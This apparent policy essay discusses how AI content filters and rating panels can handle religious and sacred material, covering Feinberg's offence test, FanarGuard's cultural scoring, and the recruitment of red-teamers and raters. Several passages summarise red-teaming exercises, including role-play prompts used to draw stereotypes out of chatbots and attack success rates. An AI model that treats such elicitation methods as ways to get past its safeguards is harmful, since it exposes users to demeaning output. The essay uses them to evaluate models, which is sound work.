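Relativism doesn't support tolerance either. Bernard Williams, in *Morality* (1972), attacked the popular argument that right and wrong are relative to a society, so nobody should interfere with another society's values. The conclusion is a moral rule for everyone, which can't exist if right and wrong are relative to a society. If a society's standards require it to punish blasphemers, a consistent relativist has to say that punishing them is right for that society.

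Pluralism, which Isaiah Berlin defended, holds that there are several genuine values, that they can conflict, and that no common scale ranks them all. A pluralist can believe that reverence and free speech both matter, and that a policy loses something whichever it puts first. Pluralism doesn't tell a company which to choose, but persistent disagreement among thoughtful people gives the company reason to doubt its own judgement, and to prefer rules that it can explain to those who disagree and change if it turns out to be wrong.

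### Important, but not safety

Another position is that these concerns matter but don't belong under AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This broad definition covers bias and privacy as well as catastrophes. A picture that demeans Sikhs could fall within it, but an animation that honours a guru could not, unless someone showed that it did harm.

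Distinguishing safety rules from rules of courtesy is useful in practice. Safety rules usually block content and override what the user wants, while a company can adjust rules of courtesy to the setting. Few people would want a filter to treat a joke about a saint the same way as instructions for making nerve gas.

Separating the two also has a drawback. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a field affect whose views institutions hear. If companies decide that desecration isn't a safety matter and make nobody else responsible for it, religious communities may have no one to raise their concerns with. Companies also apply the distinction unevenly, since many safety taxonomies already restrict erotica about consenting adults, and some restrict swearing. A company that excludes desecration on the grounds that it harms nobody should explain why it includes those categories.

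### One request for satire

Suppose a user who grew up Catholic asks a chatbot for a comic sketch in which Saint Peter runs the gates of heaven like an airport, with a fast lane for rich donors. The user plans to perform it at a ticketed comedy night. The table applies the main parts of Feinberg's test to this request.

| Feinberg's question | Answer for the sketch | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| How intense, lasting and widespread is the offence? | Probably mild for most Catholics and over in minutes | Writing it |
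| Can people easily avoid it? | Yes, they can stay away | Writing it |
| Did the audience consent to the risk? | Largely, by buying tickets to a comedy night | Writing it |
| Would only unusually sensitive people object? | No, some ordinary Catholics might | Declining |
| How much does it matter to the user? | Perhaps a good deal, given the user's upbringing | Writing it |
| Does it have value to society? | Yes, it criticises favouritism towards the rich | Writing it |
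| Is there a less offensive time or place? | A comedy night is already a suitable one | Writing it |
| Is the motive spite? | Nothing in the request suggests so | Writing it |

The chatbot should write the sketch. The answer changes if the user wants to push it as a leaflet through parishioners' doors on the morning of their priest's funeral. The parishioners couldn't easily avoid the leaflets and didn't consent to receiving them, and the timing suggests spite. Feinberg held that the offensiveness of an opinion never outweighs free expression, though the manner of expressing it sometimes can. The chatbot could therefore decline to help with the leaflets and still write the sketch for the stage. It would have to rely on the user's account of the plan, which might be false.

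Feinberg's test has two weaknesses here. It gives more weight to more intense offence, so a religion whose followers react furiously could get more protection than one whose followers suffer quietly. A company can reduce this problem by treating threats of violence as a security matter and judging comparable sketches about every religion by the same standard. The test also covers only the people involved, so a Catholic who objects on Saint Peter's behalf would say that the table leaves out the main objection.

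### What each side can keep

The case against protection is strongest when an adult privately asks for irreverent material. Other people's reverence for something isn't enough reason to refuse, because no bystander has to see the result, and the people who want to mock a sacred rule often include those it has hurt. This argument doesn't depend on relativism or on religion being false.

Defenders of such protection can still argue that a model should not be irreverent when nobody has asked for it. If a widow asks for help with her husband's funeral, a joke about his corpse or a flippant line about her God would be wrong even if she only found it distasteful. She didn't agree to that risk, and nobody loses anything if the model leaves such remarks out. A company can adopt this restraint without believing in her God or proving that they would harm her.

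## How can policy categories cover the sacred without imposing one culture's norms?

A developer who wants a model to treat sacred things with respect has to write rules that raters and filters can apply. There are at least five ways to write such rules, and developers can combine them.

| Design | What it catches | Who bears the cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A global ban on desecration | Nearly anything a believer would call desecration, including private pictures | Satirists, former believers, teachers, and faiths whose customs another faith condemns | Religions disagree about what counts as desecration |
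| A wider definition of harm | Outputs for which an objector can name a victim, such as a dead parent | People whose ordinary lives others consider harmful | Nobody can check harm to a soul, and some objectors see no victim |
| Several narrow categories | Defined wrongs against sacred objects, the dead, ritual duties and community symbols | People who make art or arguments about those things | Small faiths may be missing from the definitions |
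| A cultural score with an adjustable threshold | Anything that conflicts with one culture's norms | Minorities and dissenters inside that culture | One number mixes unrelated concerns |
| A changed response | Irreverence that nobody asked for | Users who have to read warnings or answer questions | Warnings turn into lectures, and some believers object to the output existing at all |

### One ban for everyone

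A global ban on desecration is hard to write because religions disagree about what counts as desecration. Devotees of Lord Jagannath keep prints and carvings of their god, while the SGPC forbids animated pictures of the Sikh gurus. If the ban included only what every religion condemns, it would cover very little. Enforcing every religion's rules would stop a chatbot from drawing a guru, giving a recipe for pork or telling a widow how to cook fish.

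Any ban between those extremes favours some religions over others. The benchmark Uni-SafeBench, for example, protects only "orthodox" religions from blasphemy. A general ban would also conflict with the UN Human Rights Committee's position on blasphemy laws, if companies hold themselves to the standards that bind states.

### Counting more kinds of harm

A developer could instead keep a harm-based policy but recognise more kinds of harm. *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for judging requests to a chatbot that shows how wide a range of harms such a policy can cover. Assuming the chatbot complies with a request, a language model lists everyone the answer might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. It also labels how likely and severe each effect would be, and whether it would be immediate.

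A simple formula then turns these lists into a score. For each effect, it multiplies the weights for the type of action, likelihood, severity and timing. It adds up the harms, subtracts the benefits, and classes the request as unsafe if the total is above zero. A developer can set the formula's 28 weights to match a policy, or fit them to requests that a particular group of people has labelled safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues fitted them to 500 labelled requests.

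One example is a user who asks how phishing scams work. Potential fraud against victims raises the score, and the chance that people will learn to avoid scams lowers it. The total is −0.05, so the system narrowly classes the request as safe. An operator whose users are especially vulnerable to fraud could raise the weight on deception, which might push the score above zero.

This method would work poorly for the picture of the saint in sewage. Its 16 categories of harmful action don't include desecration, and its 15 types of harmful effect don't include defilement. The nearest effects are damage to cultural artefacts, a loss of "social order, peace, culture", and brief emotions such as disgust. The system could list believers among the people affected and record their disgust as a minor effect, but the published weights give minor harms almost no importance.

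Changing the weights wouldn't solve this. If a congregation labelled 500 requests and the developer fitted the weights to those labels, the congregation's objection to desecration could only raise the weight on an existing category such as hate. The system would become stricter about other requests in that category too. None of the 28 weights is for a type of effect, so an operator who cared particularly about lost culture would have to add one. Judgements of impurity also depend less on quantity, so adding up harms suits them poorly.

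Li and colleagues acknowledge that adding harms and subtracting benefits isn't enough for safe decisions, partly because some values may have no common scale. They also warn that someone could adjust such a system to fit harmful or biased preferences. They leave it to future work to test the method with communities that hold different values. Its main advantage is that an operator can see which harms produced a verdict, which would help a community contest it.

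### Narrow categories and the people who write them

A developer who adds narrow categories can state what each one protects and what it still allows. The wordings below are illustrations that no company uses.

| Category | Would cover | Would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sacred objects and figures | A scripture, shrine or holy figure shown defiled; invented verses presented as real scripture | Criticism of doctrine, accounts of historical protests, a believer's own reinterpretation |
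| The dead | Mockery of a private person's corpse, funeral or memory | Biography, and criticism of what the person did |
| Ritual duty | Careless advice about food, dress or mourning to someone who has said they follow the rule | Advice to anyone who wants to stop following it |
| Community symbols | A flag or war memorial shown degraded | Living politicians, parties and governments |

An output that falls under one of these categories need not be forbidden. The label records which concern the output raises, and the operator chooses how to respond. If a teacher asks for a picture of Ambedkar's supporters burning the Manusmriti, the first category would not apply, because the picture would show a historical protest.

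The worst problem with a label such as "impure content" is that a rater could use it to flag a mixed-race family. Narrow categories prevent that, but someone still has to decide what is sacred. A developer in California could easily think of the Bible and the Quran but overlook a shrine known only to people in one valley.

In *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) propose that communities do more of this work themselves. They borrow "vernacularize" from the legal anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how communities adopt human rights principles and rework them in local terms. They contrast this with translation, in which specialists match a finished list to local words and hand it to the community.

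Kennedy and Vargas Campos use schools as their worked example. A general taxonomy might define misinformation as content that gives people false beliefs. In a school, false information can also damage trust between pupils and teachers and deprive pupils of a chance to develop. They therefore rename the category "Accuracy, Authenticity and Treatment Harms" and list these educational harms under it.

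A Sikh community could do something similar with misquoted scripture. A general taxonomy would treat an invented verse as a factual error. Sikhs who regard it as sacrilege might want a stricter standard for quoting scripture than for quoting a newspaper, and they could specify which texts it covers. Translating the word "misinformation" into Punjabi would not capture this concern.

The proposal is largely untested. Kennedy and Vargas Campos wrote the school example themselves and present it as one plausible result, so it doesn't show what teachers and pupils would produce. They admit that the process takes time and money, and that communities with bad experiences of research may refuse to take part. A community also has a hierarchy, so its leaders might write a category that protects restrictions other members think unfair.

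*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 San Francisco meeting of more than 45 AI specialists. The participants wanted more adaptable content filters and found that the communities most affected by AI harms had too few ways to contribute.

### FanarGuard and the frog-meat question

Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute have built a filter with a separate cultural score. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) illustrates the need for this score with an example in which a user asks whether it is OK to eat frog meat, and a model replies that it is generally safe and considered a delicacy.

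An ordinary safety filter would pass this reply, which is accurate food safety advice. But the reply conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies, and it doesn't answer a user who meant "Does my religion permit this?" FanarGuard uses two scores so that it can rate such a reply as harmless and still record the conflict.

The researchers started by searching the logs of Fanar, a chatbot with mainly Arabic-speaking users, for answers that users had flagged as contrary to Arab cultural norms. They sorted these complaints into themes and added related subjects, which gave them 27 topics. Language models then wrote 22,264 questions about those topics.

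The researchers had other models answer the questions under an instruction either to respect Arab and Middle Eastern values or to reflect "contemporary Western liberal democratic values". They added examples from public safety datasets and used machine translation to produce both Arabic and English versions.

A panel of language models then rated each answer for harmlessness and cultural alignment, each on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. The researchers averaged the judges' ratings for harmlessness but used the lowest rating for cultural alignment, so a single strict judge could make an answer count as misaligned. For example, ratings of 5, 5, 4 and 2 would produce a cultural alignment score of 2, even though their average is 4. The researchers used about 468,000 scored pairs of questions and answers to train and test small models that predict both scores.

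The researchers compared the filter with three human raters, who scored 1,448 answers for cultural alignment. About a quarter of the answers averaged below 3. The best version of the filter differed from the raters' average by 0.79 points, while each rater differed from the average of the other two by 0.80. When the researchers left the cultural examples out of the training data, the filter's error rose above one point, so it had not learned these norms from ordinary safety data.

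The filter isn't quite as good as a human rater, though. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.54 and the raters scored 0.64, even though the filter had the advantage of being compared with an average of three people, which is a steadier target than an average of two. An error of 0.79 also matters a great deal near a threshold. If an operator blocks everything below 3, the filter could easily block an answer that people would rate 3.5.

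### Whose culture does the score measure?

Fatehkia and colleagues say that they looked for sharp contrasts between Arab and Western views and did not try to represent differences among Arab communities. Two of their three human raters lived in Egypt and one in Sudan, and all three had doctorates in the social sciences. Their judgements may differ from those of a Qatari shopkeeper or a Lebanese Christian. In Brazil and Philadelphia, after all, class affected judgements of offensive acts more than country did.

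The topics also extend far beyond the sacred. Four of the 27 come under "Religious Insult & Blasphemy", and five under gender roles, including male guardianship and the oppression of women. Others are homosexuality, secularism, stem cell research and Muslim migration to the West. No topic specifically mentions a defiled scripture or the treatment of a corpse.

The instructions to the human raters show the same emphasis. The researchers gave whether women can travel alone without permission as an example of a question with strong cultural content, and whether a person may fast for only half a day as an example with none. The fasting question is closer to a ritual duty, but the researchers reasoned that its answer doesn't depend on culture. Their test therefore favours disputes between Arab and Western values over purity rules as such.

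An even-handed answer can lose points too. The judging models were told to give a 3 to an answer that balances conflicting values "without clear deference to regional norms", but they could give a 5 to one that upholds religious and family values, or to one that states neutral facts outside sensitive areas. An operator who set the threshold at 4 would therefore block many answers that simply presented both sides of a dispute.

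Starting from complaints introduces another bias. A man who dislikes an answer defending equal inheritance has a reason to flag it, but a woman who was glad to read it does not. Developers can learn from complaints what offends some users, but not how many others found the answer useful.

The two scores aren't fully separate either, because the instructions for judging harmlessness also penalised disrespect for Arab culture and Islamic values. An operator who turned off the cultural threshold would still apply some of those norms through the safety score.

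### What Fanar 2.0 changed

*Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version of Qatar's national AI platform, which now includes FanarGuard. FanarGuard checks what the platform's models produce, and the platform replaces any output that fails with a safe response.

User complaints now affect the main language model as well as the filter. The developers pair answers that users disliked with improved versions and train the model to prefer the improved ones. The cultural threshold is therefore less useful as a control, because an operator who lowers it can't bring back answers the model has learned not to give.

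Abbas and colleagues include examples of answers that the platform classes as safe but culturally misaligned. One is a recipe for Caribbean rum cake, and another describes consensual sex before marriage as a personal choice. In a third, the model tells a user that it is acceptable, for the sake of mental health, to keep a distance from parents who disapprove of the user's way of life. The first two answers go against rules about food and chastity, and the third against a duty to family, so one low score can reflect very different objections. An Egyptian Christian might not object to the cake.

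The platform treats a song in the style of the Quran more severely, labeling it unsafe as well as misaligned. Instructions for a fake antivirus program that steals data get the same labels. An operator therefore couldn't permit the song just by relaxing the cultural threshold.

Fanar 2.0 also has a much narrower protection for scripture. Its developers trained the model to put markers around Quranic verses so that another part of the platform can check the wording before the user sees it. This addresses the kind of complaint the SGPC made about Sikh verses without restricting anyone's opinions.

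Qatar's communications ministry sponsors the project, and Abbas and colleagues list "alignment with national values" as a benefit of building the whole system in Qatar. This doesn't show that the ministry chose the topics or thresholds. But when a state pays for a cultural filter, users have a strong reason to want the topics published, as the FanarGuard researchers have done.

### Three outputs and three thresholds

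The table uses invented scores and thresholds to show what an operator can and can't do with a single cultural score. Three organisations use the same filter and block any output with a safety score below 3. One runs an international assistant and sets its cultural threshold at 1, which blocks nothing on cultural grounds. A phone company sets its threshold at 2, and a mosque sets the threshold for its study app at 3.

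| Output | Safety score | Cultural score | International assistant | Phone company | Mosque's app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer that frog meat is safe to eat | 4.8 | 2.6 | Shown | Shown | Blocked |
| A birthday poem that parodies a holy verse | 4.1 | 2.2 | Shown | Shown | Blocked |
| Advice to a woman on travelling without her brother's permission | 4.7 | 1.6 | Shown | Blocked | Blocked |

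Suppose the phone company wants to protect scripture but doesn't want to restrict women. Its current setting does the opposite by allowing the parody and blocking the travel advice. Raising the threshold to 2.3 would block both, and lowering it to 1.5 would allow both. With these scores, no threshold blocks the parody and allows the advice.

Other scores might rank the two outputs more conveniently, but the company would be relying on luck. A cultural score of 1.6 doesn't show whether the judges objected to disrespect for scripture, a forbidden food or a woman's independence.

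The company could solve this problem by scoring each narrow category separately. It could set a threshold of 3 for sacred texts and not score gender roles. This would require more labelled examples, and the filter could still misjudge a particular poem, but customers would know what the company had chosen to protect.

### Changing the response

Even the mosque's app has little reason to block the answer about frog meat. It could say that the meat is safe to eat when properly cooked and that many Muslims consider it forbidden. For this question, respectful framing makes the answer more complete, because the user may be asking about health or about the religious rule.

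Asking the user works better when the request is unclear. If someone wants "something funny" to read at a grandfather's funeral, the model can ask whether the family would welcome jokes about his faith. It shouldn't ask when the request is already clear, so a comedian who wants a sketch about Saint Peter shouldn't have to explain why.

A warning suits material that users might come across unexpectedly, such as a picture of a desecrated shrine in a history lesson. It lets a believer look away without preventing anyone else from studying the event. But warnings can also become a mild form of punishment. A model that adds one to every criticism of Islam and none to criticism of Hinduism favors one religion over the other, even if the warnings seem polite.

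This approach is least helpful to a believer who thinks a picture of the saint is wrong wherever it exists, because the user still gets the picture. It may also annoy people who want direct answers. Fatehkia and colleagues measured how closely their filter's scores matched human ratings, which doesn't show whether users would prefer a warning, a question or a block. A developer could find out by testing all three with religious and non-religious users.

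### Limits on local settings

A developer who lets others adjust a filter should first decide which settings they can't change. The safety threshold should be one of them, because it has to hold even where a dangerous request has local support. In a town where many people want to punish blasphemers, a plan to attack one might fit local norms, but the model should still refuse to help.

No setting should hide information that people need for their health, their physical safety or their legal rights. In the Fanar example about distance from disapproving parents, one user may prefer the distance, while another may need it to survive violent parents. The model can mention the value of family ties, but it should also tell the second user how to get help.

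No setting should treat a group of people as a source of pollution. A rule that protects a temple can limit jokes about its altar, but it shouldn't make a model describe low-caste visitors, menstruating women or mixed-race couples as unclean. The model may explain that some people hold such beliefs, because students need to know about them to study or criticise them.

A model should frame its answers respectfully without deceiving people. It can mention a religious rule against eating frog meat, but it shouldn't claim that the meat is poisonous to keep believers from eating it. A category for sacred figures or community symbols should exclude living officials, or governments will use it to shield themselves from criticism.

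These limits arguably impose a culture of their own, because they come mostly from the ethic of autonomy. Someone who considers obedience to parents sacred, for example, may reject the exception for a user in danger. But the limits leave people free to keep their customs, and they mainly protect people who haven't agreed to a rule or can't safely leave the community that enforces it.

### Who should choose the setting?

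The developer can best enforce these limits because it controls the model that everyone else adapts. But it is poorly placed to choose every local norm, since a few employees can't know how Sikhs, Copts and atheists in many countries want a chatbot to speak. A mistake in their default setting would affect all these groups.

A deploying organisation knows better what its product is for. A mosque can reasonably offer a study app that won't parody scripture, because people choose the app for religious study and can write parodies elsewhere. A phone company with millions of customers has a weaker case for strict rules, particularly if it is the only provider in a region. Both should publish their settings so users can tell whether an answer was blocked or doesn't exist.

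A state has the weakest claim to set a cultural threshold for everyone. It can pass laws against incitement, and courts can review them. A threshold inside a filter is much harder to challenge, because citizens may never learn which answers the filter removed.

For private conversations, adult users should make the final choice within the developer's limits. That choice belongs to the person using the assistant, even if someone else pays for the account, so a father who pays for the family's account shouldn't be able to choose a religious setting for his adult daughter. A record that someone switched off the religious filter could also be dangerous in a country that punishes people for leaving their religion. A developer could reduce that risk by storing the choice only on the user's device, or by letting users state a preference in each conversation.

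Suppose two of the phone company's customers live in the same country. One is devout and wants protection from irreverence. The other has left the majority religion and wants to write satire about it.

| Who has the last word | The believer | The dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Gets protection only if the worldwide default happens to include it | Can write satire only if the same default permits it |
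| The phone company | Depends on the company's choice, but may be able to use a mosque's app instead | Depends on the company's choice, and may have no alternative |
| A state that favours the majority religion | Gets protection in every conversation, including other people's | Loses the satire, and perhaps advice about leaving the religion |
| Each user | Gets protection in their own conversations | Can write the satire |

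User control meets all of the dissenter's requests and most of the believer's. The believer can avoid irreverent answers but can't stop the dissenter from asking for them. State control would stop the dissenter, but it would also give one citizen's religion authority over another citizen's private conversation.

The believer's interests also depend on belonging to the majority. If they moved to a country where the state considered their faith a heresy, a state-controlled filter could protect the majority's scripture and block the believer's prayers. If users controlled the filter, the believer could keep their setting after moving.

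## Who should be recruited to red-team and rate outputs for these concerns?

A category for sacred objects is useful only if someone notices when a model violates it. A few well-chosen people may be enough for a red team, which succeeds if one member finds a failure that nobody else thought of. A rating panel needs to be much larger because it has to measure how many people object to an output and who they are.

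### Who does the work now

OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network*, an open call for outside testers, gives priority to geographic variety and a range of fields. The company's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* lists natural science, cybersecurity, regional political knowledge and languages as examples of useful expertise. VentureBeat reports that over 100 outside red-teamers tested GPT-4. One of GPT-4's testers, the human rights researcher Roya Pakzad, used English and Farsi prompts to look for religious bias about head coverings, according to the Financial Times (2023). These criteria don't ensure that a team includes someone who would recognise a defiled shrine, though it may.

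Many other red-teamers are computer scientists. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners in eight countries. All had a computer science background, and 15 were PhD students. *Organization Matters* (2025) covers 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, including company staff, outsourced workers, engineers and university researchers. More than half had under a year's experience.

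The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) covers the best-documented multi-country exercise, which IMDA, a Singapore government agency, ran in late 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Partner institutes in nine countries helped IMDA find 54 participants, whom it describes as experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Each country's team voted on the kinds of bias that mattered most there, then tested models in English and a regional language.

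| Country | Regional language | Main concerns about bias |
|---|---|---|
| China | Mandarin | National identity, geography, gender |
| India | Hindi | Caste, religion, gender |
| Indonesia | Indonesian | Wealth and status, geography, religion |
| Japan | Japanese | Gender, wealth and status, race |
| Malaysia | Malay | Race, religion, wealth and status |
| Singapore | Malay | Race, religion, wealth and status |
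| South Korea | Korean | Gender, geography, physical appearance |
| Thailand | Thai | National identity, wealth and status, geography |
| Vietnam | Vietnamese | Geography, gender, age |

Another 308 people from seven countries took part online, where they could also test in Tamil.

Four of the nine teams chose religion as a main concern, but IMDA combined it with race and ethnicity in one category about bias against people outside the majority. In one accepted example, a model wrote in Malay that older Malay women who don't wear a headscarf are a bad influence on teenagers. The red-teamers had good reason to flag this, since it demeans those women. A devout tester might also have wanted to report an answer that mocked the headscarf, but the category didn't cover disrespect towards a religious practice.

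IMDA describes the participants by country, language and field, but not by religion or moral outlook. The teams may also have been unusually well educated. The University of Tokyo (2024) reports that the six people from Japan came from two universities, a national research centre for language models, Japan's AI Safety Institute and a deep-learning association. Given the class gap in Brazil and Philadelphia, such a team could easily miss what many people in its own country would condemn.

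In the in-person round, one annotator per country judged the responses in the regional language, and people affiliated with IMDA judged the English ones. They accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 responses that red-teamers had flagged, about 60%. Annotators struggled to make yes-or-no choices in borderline cases, and IMDA concluded that several reviewers for each regional language would have helped. If a future exercise covered desecration in the same way, one person's religious views could determine a country's results.

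IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a larger second exercise, with over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. The exercise tested whether apps leak protected data, so it adds no evidence about religion.

### Why nationality is a poor guide

Recruiting in many countries brings in languages and local knowledge, but it doesn't ensure a range of moral views. In the 21-country study of offensive comments, differences between individuals explained about eleven times as much of the variation in ratings as country and region combined. A developer who recruits one person from each country will therefore learn very little about the views of each country as a whole.

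That comparison concerns ratings of comments, which are only indirect evidence of moral outlook. Nationality does help predict purity scores when two countries are as different as Ireland and Egypt. The comparison also doesn't prove that selecting people by purity score would work better, because those scores only weakly predicted ratings of mostly secular comments.

A developer could use several other criteria, including the Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale, a questionnaire that measures how much a person relies on each of Shweder's three ethics.

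| Criterion | What it helps to find | What it can miss | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | People who know the language and local customs | Differences of class, faith and opinion within the country | Usually low |
| Religion | People who know what a tradition holds sacred | Differences between strict and liberal members | High where a faith faces persecution |
| Religious practice | People who live by a particular rule | People who reject the rule or have left | High, because it can expose lapsed believers |
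| MFQ-2 purity score | People who care about chastity, restraint and contamination | Reactions to a defiled image, book or shrine | Moderate, because some statements concern sex |
| Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale | People who reason from duty or the sacred | Which particular things a person holds sacred | Moderate, because a high divinity score may suggest religious belief |

Religion is the most useful starting point for finding people who know a tradition, but affiliation alone is too broad, as the gap between Jensen's evangelical and mainline Presbyterians shows. A developer should therefore recruit people with different relationships to the same faith. The two questionnaires are better for checking afterwards whether the panel is varied, because applicants would soon learn which answers to give if paid work depended on a high purity score.

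Asking raters about their gender identity, sexual orientation or religious history can put them in danger. Davani and colleagues set gender quotas only for men and women because recording other gender identities is unsafe in many countries, and they didn't ask about sexual orientation. A list of people who have left a religion could be just as dangerous. Developers can ask applicants whether they know a tradition well enough to judge content about it, which doesn't require them to state a belief. They can also make every personal question optional, store the answers separately from names, and look for former members of a religion among emigrants in safer countries.

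### How many ratings are enough?

Davani and colleagues found that offensiveness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose by 0.05 for each point of purity score. If a developer compared how offensive certain comments seem to people one point above their country's average purity score and people one point below it, the two groups' ratings would differ by about 0.1.

Individual ratings vary much more than that. Their standard deviation was 1.19 in Oceania and 1.48 in Arab countries, so 1.4 is a reasonable figure for planning. The usual formula for comparing two averages is:

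n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

Here n is the number of ratings needed in each group, s is the standard deviation, and d is the gap between the groups. The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a gap where none exists at 5%. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d. The formula starts with 2 because both groups' averages are uncertain.

Detecting a gap of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1.4 takes about 3,100 ratings per group. The number required falls with the square of the gap, so about 120 per group would be enough if comments that touch the sacred produced a gap of 0.5. Nobody has measured that gap, so 0.5 is an assumption.

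The formula also assumes that the ratings are independent, but ratings from the same person usually aren't, because someone who is easily offended tends to give high ratings to everything. To correct for this, researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of ratings per person and r is the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between people. The table uses 39.5% for r, the share that individual differences explained in the 21-country study. The last row uses the number of comments each person rated in D3CODE, excluding attention checks.

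| Ratings per person | Needed per group for a gap of 0.1 | Needed per group for a gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,100 ratings from 3,100 people | 120 ratings from 120 people |
| 10 | 14,000 ratings from 1,400 people | 560 ratings from 56 people |
| 35 | 44,300 ratings from 1,270 people | 1,770 ratings from 51 people |

Having each person rate more comments reduces the number of people needed, but the benefit soon levels off. Even with unlimited comments per person, each group would need about 1,200 people to detect a gap of 0.1, or 49 to detect a gap of 0.5.

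A developer would have to screen more than 500 people in a country to find 56 who score at least a point above the national average on purity and 56 who score at least a point below it. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, which puts about one person in ten in each group. Choosing comments that raise the concern would save far more money than enlarging the panel.

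Red-teaming requires fewer people than this. A random group of about two dozen will usually include someone with a concern that one in ten people share, and deliberate recruitment can find such a person with far fewer.

### Writing the test items

People who belong to a tradition should help write the test items, because they know where a careless answer would matter. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) show how personal experience can shape a test. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many Koreans look down on, and asked them to make chatbots produce stereotypes about people like themselves.

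One participant had heard that parents in some areas hire tutors only from prestigious universities, and so told a chatbot to play a parent who interviews a tutor and then complains about the tutor to a friend. An outsider might not have thought of this scenario. The participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful, but the study had no comparison team of outsiders, so it can't show that insiders find more failures.

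Most test prompts about the sacred should be ordinary requests. IMDA told its red-teamers to replicate normal use and avoid hacking tricks. A tester could likewise ask for a funeral reading and check whether the model adds unrequested irreverence.

Dissenters and minorities from the same tradition should write items too. A panel on Hindu content, for example, needs priests, but also low-caste members and women who dispute temple rules. One of them might ask for a lesson about the burning of the Manusmriti and report a failure if the model refuses. Without such items, a developer would learn where the model is too irreverent but not where it is too deferential.

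### Asking three questions and keeping the disagreement

Raters should answer separately whether each output harms someone, whether it insults a group of people, and whether it defiles something sacred. A single question about offensiveness would mix these answers. Raters also need a way to say that they don't understand an output. In D3CODE, raters could choose "I do not understand this message", and Davani and colleagues removed those answers from most of their analysis. Developers should keep such answers for religious material, because someone who doesn't recognise a parody of a prayer can't judge whether it is disrespectful.

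Each rater should answer for themselves first. Wang and colleagues found that raters in every ethnic group thought AI-generated images would be more harmful to others than to themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, White raters averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, and Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. Other people may in fact have been more sensitive, but the instructions didn't specify who "others" were. If a developer asks whether "believers" would object, it should say which believers and record that answer separately from the rater's own.

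Raters should also explain their judgements. In Wang and colleagues' study, optional comments accompanied only 16.8% of the ratings. A developer could require one sentence whenever a rater reports desecration. The explanations might show that one rater objects to an invented verse and another to a woman reading it aloud, and the developer might want to fix only the first.

The final report should show how each group answered. In this invented example, 80 people judge a comic poem based on a funeral prayer.

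| Group of 20 raters | Harms someone | Insults a group | Defiles something sacred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising members | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Members who dispute some rules | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Former members | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Outsiders | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Only 25 of the 80 raters say the poem defiles something sacred, so a majority vote would record no problem, even though three-quarters of the practising members object. With a panel of only practising members, a majority vote would have hidden the members and former members who disagree. The developer can see from the full table who would object and why, but still has to decide whether the model should write the poem.

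### Tokens and spokesmen

A developer that recruits one Sikh, one Muslim and one Hindu, puts their photographs in a report and changes nothing is engaging in tokenism. It also burdens the recruits, who each have to represent millions of people. Several recruits from each tradition would help, as would a public list of the failures they found and what the developer did about each. If the developer rejects a finding, it should give a reason.

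Religious bodies are an easy place to find experts, but they may nominate people who agree with their leaders. Developers can limit how many recruits come from any one organisation and also advertise through women's groups, student societies and ordinary job sites. They should tell recruits to give their own views rather than speak for a whole community.

Payment can also distort the results. IMDA gave participants points for each successful exploit and bonuses for finding many. That encourages effort, but a tester who earns more by reporting more desecration has a reason to exaggerate, and paying by the hour removes that reason.

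### When the test itself is sacrilege

Red-teaming can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In Kim and colleagues' study of 20 participants, distress and negative emotions rose sharply during a 45-minute task, and participants thought less well of their group afterwards. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of them. But individual self-esteem didn't change significantly, 14 participants wanted more time, and many felt empowered by helping to protect others from harmful AI. The researchers measured effects only just before and after the task and had no comparison group, so they can't say how long the effects lasted or how much they were due to participants belonging to the stereotyped group.

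Their precautions would suit religious testers too. They warned applicants about offensive content and excluded seven who showed signs of trauma. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress, and participants could stop at any time with full pay. After the task, participants had a breathing exercise, an interview, a debriefing and an offer of free counselling.

The Korean participants had to read insults aimed at them, but a believer who asks a model to defile a scripture may feel that they have committed the offence themselves, and counselling can't resolve that. No one should have to write such a prompt or lose the job for refusing.

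Developers can divide the work by having believers describe in general terms what would be wrong and willing outsiders turn the descriptions into prompts. Believers who agree to review the results can read a summary before deciding whether to see a picture. OpenAI already has specialists evaluate models directly and give structured input through surveys, separately from red-teaming. A similar survey would suit a theologian who is happy to check quotations but won't attack a model.

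### A trial of insider teams

To find out whether recruiting insiders is worth the trouble, a developer would have to compare teams of insiders with its ordinary teams. Both should test the same version of the model, in the same languages, for the same number of hours and at the same pay. Insiders who are new to AI should receive training first.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, followed by 22,500 simulated attacks with varied instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. AI agents carried out the attacks, and the five original sets of instructions differed in several ways at once, so the result may not apply to people or to definitions in general. Still, it is a good reason to give both kinds of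 team identically worded instructions.

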